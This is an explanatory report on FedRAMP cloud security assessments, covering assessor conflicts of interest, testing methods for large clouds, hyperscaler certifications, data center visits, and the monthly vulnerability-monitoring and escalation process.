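The main objection to this system is a conflict of interest:

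1. The provider chooses the assessor.
2. The provider pays the assessor.
3. The provider can hire a different assessor next time.
4. Therefore, an assessor that wants to keep its clients has a reason to be lenient.

The first three statements are true. FedRAMP's guide advises providers to interview several firms, get at least two or three proposals, and compare prices. Certified offerings need an assessment every year, so a satisfied client can pay fees for years. The disagreement is about whether other pressures on the assessor offset the incentive to keep the client satisfied.

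Accreditation prevents a provider from hiring a friendly but unqualified firm, because FedRAMP would refuse the results. A2LA also looks at how a firm protects its judgment, and expects the 2026 standard to make firms more explicit about threats to impartiality, including financial pressure. But accreditation mostly tests a firm's procedures and basic competence. Accredited firms vary widely, so a provider can still look for a lenient one. FedRAMP's guide warns that a bad choice of assessor may cause the provider delays, extra costs and frustration, but an assessor that misses flaws would cause none of these, at least at first.

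The standard forbids paying inspectors in a way that influences their results, so a firm can't give its staff a bonus for each offering that passes. This rule protects the individual tester better than it protects the firm, whose owners still lose income if an unhappy client leaves. FedRAMP's performance standards also require that provider demands not influence assessments, but reviewers would have trouble proving a violation unless the demand was in writing.

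FedRAMP's own review is a stronger safeguard. Its staff read the package, and under the 2026 rules they expect the assessor to take part in the review and explain its methods, findings and concerns. When a provider applies to FedRAMP directly, the assessor no longer recommends for or against certification, so the provider has no favorable recommendation to press for, though each finding still matters. On the older route with an agency sponsor, assessors generally still make a full recommendation.

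Reviewers noticed the poor deliverables and sent packages back, so the review does catch some bad work. But the firms responsible had all passed accreditation, and the problems persisted. FedRAMP's account doesn't distinguish whether the poor work came from leniency, haste or lack of skill. A reviewer can see that a required test is missing from a package, but would find it much harder to notice a server that both the provider and the assessor left out. Public evidence about individual assessments is scarce, outside a few disputes such as the one over Microsoft's government cloud.

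Reputation is the usual answer to the worry about replacement. An assessor with 200 offerings would be foolish to please one client at the risk of remediation, which could delay all the others. This argument is good for small clients but weaker for a hyperscaler, whose many services probably bring in far more work than an ordinary offering does. Reputation also depends on what people can find out. FedRAMP keeps consultations in the assessor's performance record and shares them with A2LA, but doesn't label the assessor on the Marketplace at that stage. Meanwhile, providers can tell each other which assessors are easy to work with.

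Liability is a limited check on assessors. According to NATA, the 2026 standard for inspection bodies newly requires them to analyze the risks of their work, estimate what they could owe, and hold enough insurance or reserves to cover it. This helps ensure that a firm can pay if someone wins a claim. But the assessor's contract is with the provider, which has little reason to sue over a report that was too favorable. An agency that relied on the report is not a party to that contract.

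These safeguards work best against crude misconduct, such as inventing a test result, which could end a firm's FedRAMP business. They do less to prevent biased judgment calls. An assessor might accept a narrow system boundary, or agree that 20 servers are a fair sample of 2,000, and could defend either decision in good faith. There is no good public evidence on how often assessors resolve such questions in the provider's favor. FedRAMP has reduced their incentive to do so but has not removed it.

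### Government teams as an alternative

An agency's own verification team avoids this conflict because the provider doesn't select the team, pay its salaries or replace it the next year. Before the 2026 rules, an agency could use such a team if its authorizing official vouched for it, although FedRAMP recommended a recognized assessor.

This arrangement has its own conflict of interest, because an agency that sponsors an offering usually wants to use it, and the team's managers may press it to approve. The same official vouches for the team's independence and decides whether to authorize the service. A team that examines a large cloud once every few years will also get less practice than a firm that does it all year.

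Other agencies may also be reluctant to rely on an assessment by a non-accredited assessor. According to FedRAMP's *Leveraging an Authorization*, an archived page from 2012, packages without an accredited assessor did not meet the Joint Authorization Board's independence requirements and could not go to the Board for review. Assessments by non-accredited assessors seem to have been rare. In June 2026, the Marketplace entry FedRAMP kept for work by non-recognized assessors listed one assessment.

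The 2026 rules are closing this option for FedRAMP certification. FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) requires Class B providers to be assessed yearly by a recognized firm or FedRAMP itself, and doesn't list agency teams. The requirement takes full effect for existing Rev5 certifications with the first assessment that starts after 1 January 2027. An authorizing official can still ask for extra testing before accepting the risk of a service, but it can't replace the assessment FedRAMP requires.

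If FedRAMP's own staff did the assessments, providers couldn't choose their testers, and every agency would have the same source. FedRAMP does this only for services it has explicitly prioritized and calls it "extremely rare". The obstacle is mainly money and staff, since section 3611 of the Act permits outside assessors but doesn't require them. FedRAMP reads the law as no longer relying on third parties by default. It keeps them, according to FedRAMP's *Independent Assessment Services*, because private firms can expand with demand and because the provider, instead of the taxpayer, pays for the initial assessment. Section 3611 also doesn't require the provider to be the one that hires the firm. FedRAMP could perhaps assign assessors centrally without a change to that section, but it would need a budget to pay them or a lawful way to collect the fees from providers.

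## How an assessor tests a large cloud

In a Rev5 assessment, the assessor compares what the provider has written about its security with what the running system does. For offerings with an agency sponsor, FedRAMP set out the order of work in its January 2025 playbook. Each stage produces a document:

| Document | Who writes it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| System security plan | Provider | How the offering meets each control |
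| Security assessment plan | Assessor (both sides sign) | What the assessor will test, how and when |
| Security assessment report | Assessor | Results, remaining risks and a recommendation |
| Plan of action and milestones | Provider | A repair plan for each open weakness |
| Authorization letter | Agency's authorizing official | Acceptance of the risk for that agency |
| Review report | FedRAMP | Problems to fix before certification |

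The 2026 rules no longer require a separate assessment plan or report. However, according to FedRAMP, a sponsoring agency can still ask for both.

### Planning and testing

An agency can review the documents one by one or wait for the whole set. FedRAMP recommends reviewing them one by one, with the agency approving the assessment plan before testing starts. If the agency objects to the plan later, the assessor may have to repeat work.

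The plan lists the controls the assessor will test and describes the sampling method and the penetration test. It also sets rules of engagement, such as which systems the testers may attack. The provider reviews the plan and can ask for adjustments before signing it.

The provider's developers are supposed to leave the offering unchanged during testing, because changes could make the findings out of date. A small software company can do this for a few weeks, but a hyperscaler's engineers release changes constantly, and the playbook doesn't explain how a hyperscaler would pause them.

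For each control, the assessor can read documents, interview staff and test the system. Suppose a provider writes that it disables the accounts of departing employees within a day. The assessor reads the procedure and asks the administrators how they learn that someone has left. It then takes a list of 25 people who left recently and checks their accounts. If any account still works, the assessor marks the control "other than satisfied". It gives the same mark if the provider admits that part of the control is only planned.

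Interviews help the assessor understand why engineers built something the way they did and how it might fail. In its current guidance, FedRAMP tells assessors to test those explanations through their own research. The 2026 rules also require assessors to examine the technical measures themselves, including the underlying code where appropriate. FedRAMP warns them not to "simply review documentation or screenshots", although an agency sponsor can still ask for screenshots.

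The technical tests include vulnerability scans, in which software searches machines for known flaws. FedRAMP has proposed optional checklists for checking that the scans cover every component in the provider's inventory, and that the inventory lists every component that appears in the scans. The checklists also cover whether the scanner's logins failed less than 10 percent of the time, because a scanner can examine much less of a machine it can't log in to.

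### Penetration testing

A scanner mostly reports flaws one at a time, while a penetration tester tries to combine them as an attacker would. On a large cloud, for example, the tester might open an ordinary customer account and try to reach another customer's files or the tools the provider's staff use to run the service.

FedRAMP's penetration test guidance covers the threats and lines of attack to consider, the scope, the schedule, and the assessor's staffing. The assessor includes its test plan as an appendix to the assessment plan and attaches the results to the final report, so agencies can compare the planned test with the one performed.

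Under the 2026 rules, the yearly assessment of a Class B offering must cover the basic control on penetration testing. For Classes C and D, it must cover two stricter controls, one on using independent testers and one on "red team" exercises, which simulate a real attack on the organization. A failed attack is limited evidence of security because the testers have less time than a determined intruder and must follow the agreed rules.

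### Chain of custody

The provider being tested handles much of the evidence. For instance, its staff often run the scans because they already have the access and the tools. When they do, FedRAMP's November playbook on continuous monitoring (FedRAMP, 2025) requires the assessor either to watch on site or to be able to monitor and verify the results by other means.

The assessor is also responsible for the chain of custody of the documents it writes. Any document it gives the provider must be in a format that the provider can't alter or that lets the assessor detect changes. A digitally signed file would meet the second condition.

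The phrase "other means" could cover several methods, which the playbook does not rank. An assessor could repeat the scan on some of the machines, which would give it independent evidence. It could also watch the scan over a video link, or compare the results with the provider's logs. That comparison is weaker evidence because the provider controls both the results and the logs.

The 2026 rules give the provider more control over the file. The provider places the assessor's summaries in its own Security Decision Record and may change their presentation but not their meaning. The assessor must then check that the provider has included them properly, which protects the findings only if the assessor compares the two versions carefully.

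### From draft findings to a decision

The assessor's report usually goes through several drafts because the provider repairs some weaknesses during the assessment. The assessor tests the repairs and lists the repaired weaknesses as corrected during testing, separately from those that remain open. An agency can therefore see that a provider had a serious flaw in March even if the provider fixed it by April.

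The provider can contest a finding or ask for an exception in three ways:

- A false positive is a flaw that the scanner reported but that doesn't exist.
- A risk adjustment lowers the rating of a real flaw because other protections make it harder to exploit or less damaging.
- An operational requirement is a flaw that the provider can't remove, often because the service would stop working as intended.

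If the assessor hasn't validated one of these requests, the authorizing official must approve it before authorizing the service. FedRAMP won't accept an operational requirement for a High-risk vulnerability, although the provider may use other protections to reduce the risk.

The provider checks the final report for quality and completeness before it goes to the authorizing official. It also adds each remaining risk to its plan of action and milestones. The assessor and the provider then brief the agency together. The assessor presents its methods and results, and the provider explains how and when it will resolve the remaining risks. FedRAMP's guidance suggests material for a 70-minute discussion. For a cloud with a hundred or more services, that leaves less than a minute per service, so officials who want detail have to read the report.

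The agency can ask for more tests. If it accepts the risk, the authorizing official signs the letter and FedRAMP starts its own review. FedRAMP checks whether the package describes the offering clearly and whether the testing was adequate, and looks for weaknesses that the provider must address first. It sends its draft findings to the provider, the assessor and the agency at least a week before they all meet. The provider and assessor then correct the package, and FedRAMP checks it for remaining gaps.

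FedRAMP won't certify an offering with an open High risk, so it can refuse a package whose risks an agency has already accepted. When FedRAMP proposed the checklists, it said that its first reviews often found problems that needed significant rework, and that because of its backlog it often found them months after submission.

### The annual reassessment

On the Rev5 route, the yearly assessment doesn't have to repeat the whole initial one. According to the November 2025 playbook, the yearly scope includes:

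- a core set of controls that FedRAMP selects;
- controls affected by changes since the last assessment, unless an assessor has already tested them as part of the change;
- weaknesses that the provider reports as closed;
- exceptions, and weaknesses that await a fix from another company;
- controls that the provider has marked as not applicable;
- any control that has gone untested for three years.

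The 2026 rules keep the core set and the three-year limit. They also require the assessor to reassess every control that had a negative finding in the previous assessment. The rules apply to existing Rev5 offerings starting with their 2027 assessments.

The new core list includes about 80 of the 322 controls at Class C and about 100 of the 409 at Class D. FedRAMP recommends testing every control each year, but a provider that wants a cheaper assessment can spread the controls outside the core list over three years.

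Only one physical and environmental control, the one on physical access, is on the yearly list for any class. Assessors can wait up to three years to test the other 18 at Class C and the other 25 at Class D, unless something has changed or failed. An annual assessment of a hyperscaler can therefore be mostly about software and accounts.

### Changes between assessments

A cloud can change a lot in a year, so providers also have duties when they make a "significant change", meaning one likely to affect security. The November 2025 playbook distinguishes three kinds of significant change.

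Cloud providers do not need the authorizing official's approval for routine recurring changes, such as installing ordinary patches, updating firewall rules, or adding capacity when demand rises.

Adaptive changes, which need approval, are less regular improvements that take some planning but don't bring major new risks. One of the playbook's examples is adding models to an AI service that the agency has already approved, as long as this doesn't expose federal customer data to new services.

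Transformative changes alter the risk of the service or what its customers must do to use it safely, and they also need approval. They can include moving large amounts of federal data to another data center, or adding an AI capability that affects federal data in a new way, for example by sending the data to a new outside service or training a model on it. A small provider may go years without making one, while a hyperscaler may make several a year.

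In the AI examples, how a change is classified depends on what happens to federal data. The playbook's criteria don't include how capable a new model is or how much computing power it uses. An expansion that added thousands of chips to an existing service might count as routine if the provider regularly added capacity this way.

For an adaptive or transformative change, the provider first gives the official an analysis of the security effects. The assessor writes a test plan, and the official approves the request and the plan. The provider then makes the change, the assessor tests it, and the official decides whether to accept the result. If not, the provider must fix the problem or return to the old version. For a small adaptive change, the official may accept a letter from the assessor instead of a test plan and report.

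The 2026 rules are moving away from prior approval. In its May 2026 preview, FedRAMP described a shift from requests to notifications, and AWS already describes its duty as sending "Significant Change Notifications" to agencies. An agency that dislikes a change can still reconsider its own authorization, but it can no longer hold up the change beforehand.

### The three hyperscalers' certifications

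The three companies' main cloud offerings all hold Rev5 certifications. Google also has a 20x certification for one AI product.

| Offering | Route and class | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| AWS US East/West | Rev5, Class C | Amazon's standard US cloud regions |
| AWS GovCloud | Rev5, Class D | Amazon's separate regions for government work |
| Azure Commercial | Rev5, Class D | All public Azure regions in the United States |
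| Azure Government | Rev5, Class D | Government regions in Arizona, Texas and Virginia |
| Google Cloud | Rev5, Class D | Google's public cloud and the infrastructure under it |
| Google Workspace | Rev5, Class D | Email, documents and other office software |
| Gemini for Government | 20x, Class B | Google's AI product for agencies |

AWS gives the classes of its two offerings on a page it updated on 11 November 2026. The Azure entries combine Microsoft's list of regions with a post in which Microsoft confirms the High level for both clouds. The Google entries come from Google Cloud's *FedRAMP overview*, FedRAMP's Marketplace page *Google Services (Google Cloud Platform Products and underlying Infrastructure)*, and Google Cloud's page on its 20x certification.

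Amazon keeps its offering at Class D, FedRAMP's strictest baseline, in separate government regions. Microsoft and Google have also certified their public US clouds at Class D, so their assessors apply that baseline to systems that ordinary companies use too.

These certifications have lasted a long time. FedRAMP lists AWS US East/West as certified since 1 May 2013, with 107 letters from agencies authorizing its use. For Azure Commercial, it gives a date of 3 May 2019 and 89 letters. Google Cloud's current certification dates from December 2019 and Workspace's from October 2021. One agency can use several offerings from the same company. For example, FedRAMP's Marketplace page *United States Securities and Exchange Commission* lists both AWS offerings among that agency's 30 authorizations.

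Each certification covers a list of services, and the lists have grown. In Google Cloud's 2018 Moderate assessment, Coalfire recommended authorizing the platform and 49 products. By May 2024, more than 100 Google services had certification at the High level, according to Washington Technology's *Google Cloud obtains FedRAMP High certification for more than 100 services* (2024). They included Vertex AI, Google's platform for building and running AI models. In an older post, AWS counted 78 services in US East/West and 70 in GovCloud. These totals are a poor basis for comparing the clouds because they come from different years and each company decides what counts as one service.

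Google Cloud's July 2026 scope list includes services for training and tuning AI models. An assessor testing one of these services checks, for example, who can log in, whether the data is encrypted, and whether the software has known flaws. The controls don't require the assessor to find out what models customers train or how much computing they use.

A service on the list may also have features that no assessor has tested yet. AWS treats generally available features of its listed services as in scope unless it specifically excludes them, and has them tested "at the next opportunity for assessment". A feature released just after an annual assessment could go untested for almost a year.

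Google names Coalfire as the assessor for both Google Cloud and Workspace. Coalfire also did the 2018 assessment, so the relationship goes back at least eight years. The public record doesn't show whether another firm did any of the assessments in between.

The current assessors of AWS and Azure are harder to identify. In the post that counted its services, AWS mentioned only an accredited assessor. ExecutiveBiz's *Veris Group Concludes FedRAMP High-Impact Level Assessment of 3 New AWS GovCloud* named Veris Group, by then part of Coalfire, but that report is too old to show who does the work now. In its summary of Azure's authorizations, Microsoft names the government bodies that granted them but not the firm that did the tests. This should become easier to check, because FedRAMP's *20x Class A Related Rules* (2026) lists the current assessor among the facts providers should generally publish.

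### Visits to data centers

The main physical control is PE-03, on physical access. The version in Cloudaware's *PE-3 Physical Access Control (L)(M)(H)* requires a provider to secure its keys and other access devices, inventory them at least once a year, and change locks or combinations when someone loses a key or leaves. The yearly interval comes from FedRAMP's older values. FedRAMP's 2026 page for this family of controls, *Physical and Environmental Protection*, lets the provider choose how often to review its physical security policy.

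These controls set duties for the provider and do not require the assessor to visit a building. Assessors are expected to visit because that is FedRAMP's usual practice. In a statement of 11 May 2021 reported by MeriTalk, FedRAMP said that assessors typically work on site, including when they test the physical and environmental controls of data centers.

FedRAMP made that statement because it was letting assessors test certain data centers remotely during the COVID-19 pandemic, an exception that Edwards (2021) also reported in *FedRAMP Issues Guidance on Remote Data Center Testing*. Assessors needed permission from the authorizing official or a delegate, and had to describe every remote test, and any changes to the normal procedure, in the assessment plan. Data Center Dynamics expected FedRAMP to drop the exception when the pandemic eased (*FedRAMP allows 3PAOs to undertake remote assessments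 of data centers*). It is unclear whether FedRAMP formally did so. Its 2026 rules on independent assessments require a yearly test of physical access but don't mention site visits.

Coalfire's *Establishing Remote Data Center Assessment Standards* (2020) has the best public description of a visit. It is based on payment-card assessments but offers advice for other sectors, including government. Assessors look at locks, badge readers and biometric scanners at the entrances and around side rooms, cages and cabinets. They check where guards sit, where cameras point, who watches the video, and how visitors sign in. They may also ask for visitor logs and badge records.

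A Coalfire author wrote that walking through a data center in person normally took "well under an hour", and advised allowing two hours for a remote assessment. In one remote assessment, the client pushed a laptop around the data center on a cart while the assessor watched through its webcam. A hyperscaler's building is probably larger than those the author had in mind, so a visit could take longer. Even so, an assessor on a short tour of locks and cameras couldn't count tens of thousands of servers or tell what they were running.

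How assessors choose which buildings to visit is not public. The 2026 rules allow "representative samples" if the provider documents and explains them, and the older assessment plan has an appendix on sampling. But neither the rules on independent assessments nor the 2025 playbooks set a minimum number of buildings or require a random choice. An assessor of a company with 50 similar data centers might visit five, or all of them over several years, and an outsider could not tell which.

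Microsoft's statement that its High authorization covers all public US regions therefore does not show that an assessor has been inside every building. There seems to be no public record of which sites assessors have visited, how long they stayed, or how much notice the companies had. Agencies with access to the security packages may know some of this.

### How a 20x assessment differs

A 20x assessor spends less time on individual settings and more on the software that checks them. If a provider has a program that searches its firewall settings for faults, the assessor reads the program's code, finds out which machines it covers, and checks what happens when it finds a fault.

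FedRAMP divides this work into verification, which means checking whether the provider has done what it documented, and validation, which means checking whether the measure has the intended effect. For a firewall, the assessor first confirms that rules to block traffic are in place, preferably by looking at the source from which engineers deploy them. It then looks for evidence that the firewall is blocking traffic, such as counts of blocked and permitted connections.

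In a 20x assessment, the assessor must cover every Key Security Indicator each year, whereas a Rev5 provider can spread most controls over three years. The assessor must also check every applicable program rule. FedRAMP acknowledges that its hundreds of new rules make assessments considerably broader, but it expects most of the checks to be quick.

The assessor reports what it examined, what evidence it found, and where it disagrees with the provider. FedRAMP then decides whether to certify. The 2026 rules apply verification and validation to Rev5 as well, so the two routes' methods are becoming more alike, though a Rev5 assessor still works through controls.

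20x has barely been tried on the hyperscalers' own products. Google's Gemini for Government has a single agency authorization.

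## The monthly monitoring deliverables

Between yearly assessments, a Rev5 provider gives its agency customers new security evidence every month. Most of it covers which known software flaws the provider's scanners found and when the provider will fix them. This routine is ending. FedRAMP (2026) called it "insufficient" in a June notice, when most Rev5 offerings still followed it. The replacement, FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026), becomes mandatory on 7 December 2026, with a grace period until 7 March 2027. Providers that haven't switched still use the November 2025 playbook on continuous monitoring, which merged ten older guides.

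The core of the monthly routine predates FedRAMP. A 2010 draft design, *Proposed Security Assessment & Authorization for U.S. Government Cloud Computing*, would have required providers to scan all their servers every month, fix high-severity flaws within 30 days of discovery, and fix moderate ones within 90 days. An older FedRAMP training course on continuous monitoring has the same deadlines, and the 2025 playbook still counts repairs as late after 30 and 90 days. The clearest change is that providers now update their list of planned repairs monthly, rather than quarterly as in the draft. The draft also included a quarterly search for "rogue" machines attached to the system. The playbook has no separate search for them, but it requires an automated inventory every month.

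### The monthly package

Each month the provider scans its operating systems, web applications and databases. An operating system scan typically logs in to each machine and compares the installed software with a list of known flaws. A web application scan sends requests to a site and checks whether it mishandles any. A database scan examines the database software and its settings. The provider then updates its records and uploads them for agencies to read.

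| Item | What it contains | When it is due |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | The machines, databases and other components inside the boundary | Every month |
| Plan of action and milestones | Open weaknesses and the repair plan for each | Every month |
| Raw scan files | The scanner's full output | Every month, if an agency's agreement requires it |
| Deviation requests | Requests for an exception for a particular flaw | When the provider wants an exception |
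| Summary report | Trends, overdue repairs and decisions that agencies need to make | Recommended for the monthly meeting |

The provider must run the scans in any case, but its agreement with the agency determines whether it also hands over the raw files. Without such an agreement, an agency may get the list of flaws but be unable to compare it with the scan results, so it has to trust that the provider listed everything the scanner found.

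FedRAMP's position on this has varied. The older training course listed scan files among the items every provider submits monthly. In April 2026, FedRAMP's *RFC-0026 Clarifying CA-7 Continuous Monitoring Expectations for Rev5 Providers* proposed that providers staying with the old process should share their scans with FedRAMP and all agency customers.

The plan of action and milestones is a running list of security flaws and the plans to fix them. An entry might record that the scanner found a flaw in a database program on 3 March, that the flaw affects 30 servers, and that engineers will install a patch by 28 March. Once they have installed it, the provider closes the entry and attaches evidence. According to the FedRAMP course, even low-severity flaws belong on the list, although they have no fixed deadline.

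Some entries stay open for a long time. To have a flaw treated as a false positive, a risk adjustment or an operational requirement, the provider files a deviation request for an agency to decide. A suspected false positive stays on the open list until the provider has approval to remove it. A flaw the provider can't repair stays there unless circumstances change, such as when the provider moves to a different technology. A flaw that another company has to fix, such as a bug in a purchased firewall, stays open until the provider has installed the fix.

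A monthly scan of running containers would miss many of them, because a container is a packaged program that a cloud can start and stop within minutes. Providers instead scan the image, the template for the container, and may run only containers whose image they have scanned in the past 30 days. Engineers are supposed to repair the image and replace the container rather than patch a running container.

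### How agencies can check the evidence

The playbook has detailed rules about the form of the evidence, because a monthly letter stating that the scans had gone well would be weak evidence. The scanner's findings must be in a machine-readable format, such as XML, CSV or JSON. If the scanner can produce several formats, the provider must choose the one with the most information. The findings must also identify each affected machine by a unique label that matches the inventory.

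An analyst who has both files can therefore compare them automatically. Suppose the inventory lists 1,200 machines and the scans cover 1,130 of them, or 94.2 percent. According to the training course, FedRAMP would reject scans covering less than 95 percent of the inventory unless the provider had a good explanation. Where possible, the files also show whether the scanner logged in to each machine, which it should do whenever it can on Moderate and High systems. If logins failed on 120 of the 1,130 machines, 10.6 percent of the scans were unauthenticated, above the course's limit of 10 percent.

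The US government's National Vulnerability Database scores many flaws from 0 to 10 on a public scale, and a provider must start from that score when rating a flaw's severity. If the provider thinks the score is too high for its own system, it has to request a deviation. It must also include the flaw's public reference number, so that agencies can look up the flaw.

The scanner's settings matter because someone could make the results look better by switching off a group of tests. The assessor validates the settings during the initial assessment. After that, the provider must supply machine-readable evidence that they haven't changed, and any change beyond normal updates needs the authorizing official's approval. The provider must switch on every test that can't damage the system. It must also prove that the scanner's list of known flaws is recent, since a scanner with an old list would miss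 newly discovered flaws.

Each unique vulnerability gets its own entry in the plan of action and milestones. A provider may split one flaw into several entries, for example because it will repair two kinds of machine in different ways, but it can't combine several flaws into one entry. Otherwise an "outdated web software" entry could cover 60 flaws, and an agency couldn't tell whether the provider had fixed 59 of them or only one. However, the number of entries doesn't show how widespread the flaws are, because a flaw on one server can add as much to the total as a flaw on 10,000.

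All these checks rely on files that the provider produces. An analyst who compares the inventory with the scans can find a machine that is missing from one, but not from both. The playbook partly addresses this by requiring an automated tool that catalogs everything inside the boundary each month, so that the inventory doesn't depend on engineers remembering to add new servers. The tool protects well against forgetfulness, but less well against a provider that wants to hide a machine, because the provider decides where the tool searches.

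### Sampling from identical servers

Providers normally scan their whole inventory every month. On a very large cloud, many servers are copies of a few standard images, so most of those scans would give the same result. The playbook therefore lets providers scan a sample. In its example, 1,000 servers built from the same system image count as one "unique inventory item," and the provider can scan some of them and apply the results to the rest. This holds even while an update has reached only some of the servers, if the provider manages them all as a group and updates them within an approved time.

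The provider has to meet several conditions first:

- It needs a technical method for showing that the servers are identical, and must test that method every year.
- It must choose the servers at random each month and describe how it does so.
- The assessor must attest that the sample represents the whole group.
- The authorizing official must approve the plan before sampling starts.

FedRAMP recommends against scanning only a sample of the components that outsiders can reach without a private connection. The provider should scan all of these components because an attacker can try any of them.

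The playbook doesn't set a sample size, although the size strongly affects the chance of finding altered servers. Suppose that 10 of the 1,000 servers have drifted from the standard image and that the provider scans a new random sample of 50 each month. The chance of scanning at least one of the 10 is about 40 percent in any month and about 95 percent over six months. If only one server has drifted, the chance of scanning it is 5 percent in any month and about 46 percent over a year.

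Choosing a new random sample of servers each month is also important. If the provider scanned the same 50 every time, its staff could keep those 50 in perfect condition, and the scans would reveal nothing about the other 950.

An unexpected variance occurs when one of the scanned servers has a flaw that the others don't, and the provider's documented update schedule doesn't explain the difference. The provider must discuss every unexpected variance with the authorizing official when it submits its next plan of action and milestones. Where appropriate, it also adds a high-risk entry to the plan, finds out why the server was different, and corrects it.

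The cause might just be a failed update. But sampling only works if the servers are identical, so one odd server casts doubt on the results for the other 999. The authorizing official can withdraw permission to sample after a single variance, and the provider must then resume scanning all 1,000.

### The shared monthly meeting

A provider whose offering has more than one agency authorization must set up a joint process, called collaborative continuous monitoring, with its customers. The provider then doesn't have to answer the same questions separately for each agency, and the agencies can share the work of reviewing the evidence.

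FedRAMP's *Collaborative ConMon Quick Guide*, published in August 2023, explains how to run collaborative continuous monitoring. The provider drafts a charter covering the group's members, meetings, documents and decision-making. It uploads the monthly package on a regular day and holds a one-hour meeting a week later. FedRAMP suggests meeting on a Tuesday, Wednesday or Thursday, in the early afternoon Eastern time so that agencies in other time zones can attend. Authorizing officials usually send someone from their security staff. Assessors normally come only when they have something to present, such as the annual assessment results.

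The group can't discuss every flaw in an hour, so it concentrates on overdue repairs, deviation requests, and flaws whose repair depends on another company. It also discusses planned changes and any security incidents. If nothing important has happened, the provider can post its reports and cancel the meeting.

Most successful groups make decisions in one or both of two ways. They can authorize a few agencies to vote for the group, and FedRAMP recommends at least two voting members. Or the provider can announce a comment period, usually two weeks, and a request counts as approved if no one objects by the end. This means a deviation request can pass without anyone having read it, but requiring unanimous votes would be impractical for an offering like AWS US East/West, which has 107 authorization letters.

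If agencies are inattentive, FedRAMP doesn't make up for it. FedRAMP acknowledges in the playbook that it lacks the capacity to actively monitor every Rev5 offering. It checks that the annual assessment package is complete, that the assessor's latest report recommends continued authorization, and that the Marketplace shows the right status.

The Joint Authorization Board centrally monitored the offerings it had approved until OMB's July 2024 memorandum ended that arrangement. FedRAMP later admitted that the requirements had changed "unexpectedly and abruptly" for providers.

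### What happens when a provider falls behind

The playbook recommends four levels of escalation for agencies:

1. In a detailed finding review, the provider investigates a problem and reports its cause and remedy.
2. For a corrective action plan, the provider analyzes the root cause and submits a formal repair plan with dates. The system's owner signs the plan, and the authorizing official approves it.
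3. In a suspension, the agency temporarily withdraws its authorization and may stop using the service.
4. In a revocation, the agency ends its authorization and moves its data elsewhere.

The first two levels have specific triggers. The main ones for the monthly package are:

| Problem | Detailed finding review | Corrective action plan |
|---|---|---|
| Late repairs, high severity | Five or more flaws older than 30 days | Five or more flaws older than 60 days |
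| Late repairs, moderate severity | Ten or more flaws older than 90 days | Ten or more flaws older than 120 days |
| More unique vulnerabilities than at authorization | A rise of 20 percent or 10 flaws, whichever is greater | The same trigger again within six months |
| Unauthenticated scans | 10 percent or more of the scans, for the first time in six months | Another case within six months |
| Late or inaccurate documents | Any case | Another case within six months |
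| Concealment | None | Failure to report known issues, or manipulation of scans to avoid a trigger |

These are minimum levels, so an agency can respond more severely, and it can adopt only some of the triggers. The table has no numbers for suspension or revocation because agencies usually reach those levels when a provider fails to complete its plan on time. Before escalating, the authorizing official normally notifies the provider and gives it a chance to reply, but can skip this step if the problem is severe. The official can also choose just to watch the provider more closely.

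Some of the triggers are oddly chosen. A provider that deliberately manipulates its scans faces the same minimum response as one that delivers its annual assessment plan less than 60 days before the anniversary of its authorization. The threshold for late repairs is also the same for clouds of every size. Five late repairs might be a small fraction of the open flaws at a hyperscaler but a large fraction at a small software company. Since the trigger requires five late repairs, a provider could leave four high-severity flaws open for a year without reaching it.

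Each agency applies these levels to its own authorization, so one agency might suspend a service while another keeps using it. FedRAMP's April 2026 proposal described a separate process that could end a provider's certification for the whole government. A provider would fail any month in which it didn't hold the meeting or share the required information. FedRAMP would notify all agencies after the first failure and put a public remediation label on the offering after the third. After a fifth failure, the provider would lose its certification and be off the Marketplace for at least six months. Each failure would restart a 12-month clock.

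This process would have penalized a provider for failing to report flaws, but not for having too many of them. It was written as guidance for one of the Rev5 controls. In June, FedRAMP decided to remove nearly all such guidance from the baselines and put its requirements in the general rules.

### An example

If an offering had 200 unique vulnerabilities when an agency authorized it, the agency should start a detailed finding review once the number rises by 40, because 20 percent of 200 is 40, which is above the minimum of 10. For an offering with a baseline of 30, 20 percent is only 6, so the threshold is 10.

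On 5 May, the provider uploads a package with 245 unique vulnerabilities, 45 above the baseline. Six of them are high-severity flaws that the scanner found on 2 April, 33 days earlier. The increase over the baseline reaches one trigger, and the old high-severity flaws reach a second, which requires only five. The agency asks the provider to explain both.

The provider replies that a software company released a large batch of patches just before the scan, and that the scanner listed every missing patch as a new flaw. This is plausible, and the agency can check it against the next scan. If the total had grown because the provider had added a large new service, it could have asked the agency to approve a higher baseline. The provider says that repairing the six high-severity flaws breaks a feature that customers use, and that its engineers need more time.

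By the 5 June package, the total is down to 215, but the provider has repaired only one of the six flaws. The other five are 64 days old, so the agency should require a corrective action plan. If the provider had repaired two, only four would be left and this trigger wouldn't apply. If the total had still been 245, the agency could have treated that as a repeat of the first trigger, and a repeat also leads to a corrective action plan.

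More than two months after the scanner found five serious flaws, the recommended minimum response is still a written plan. The provider has to analyze the root cause and commit to a date for the repairs. The agency uploads its letter about the plan to FedRAMP's repository. If the provider misses the agreed date, the agency can suspend its authorization and must then notify FedRAMP.

### How well monthly monitoring works

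The biggest advantage of the monthly cycle is its regularity. An agency doesn't need technical experts to notice that a package hasn't arrived, and a provider that sends one every month has to keep its scanners and inventory working. The common format also makes it easier for an analyst to compare this month's list with last month's, or to compare two providers that use the same public severity scores.

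A series of packages also reveals trends that a yearly assessment could miss. The sample report in the FedRAMP guide from 2023 has a table with illustrative figures for six months:

| Severity | Feb | Mar | Apr | May | Jun | Jul |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Moderate | 11 | 12 | 11 | 11 | 12 | 14 |
| Low | 21 | 21 | 21 | 21 | 12 | 10 |
| Total | 32 | 33 | 32 | 32 | 25 | 28 |

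The offering goes from no high-severity flaws to four in two months, even though the total falls from 32 to 28. An agency should ask about that increase. The table shows it before any of the playbook's numerical triggers for rising totals or late high-severity repairs would apply.

The most obvious weakness is that the provider scans itself. An assessor validates the scanner's settings at the start and returns for the annual assessment, but in most months no independent party observes the scans. The rules on settings and inventories make careless mistakes easier to find, but they would do less to stop a provider from deliberately altering the files before uploading them.

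Even an honest provider can time its scans to get better results. The FedRAMP training course advised providers to scan soon after installing their monthly patches. In its example, a company takes two weeks to install Microsoft's monthly updates. If it scans after one week, every missing update appears as a new vulnerability, but a scan soon after the two weeks finds only the updates its engineers missed. The advice is sensible, because otherwise agencies would spend time on flaws that the provider was about to fix anyway, but it also means that agencies see the system when it is close to its best.

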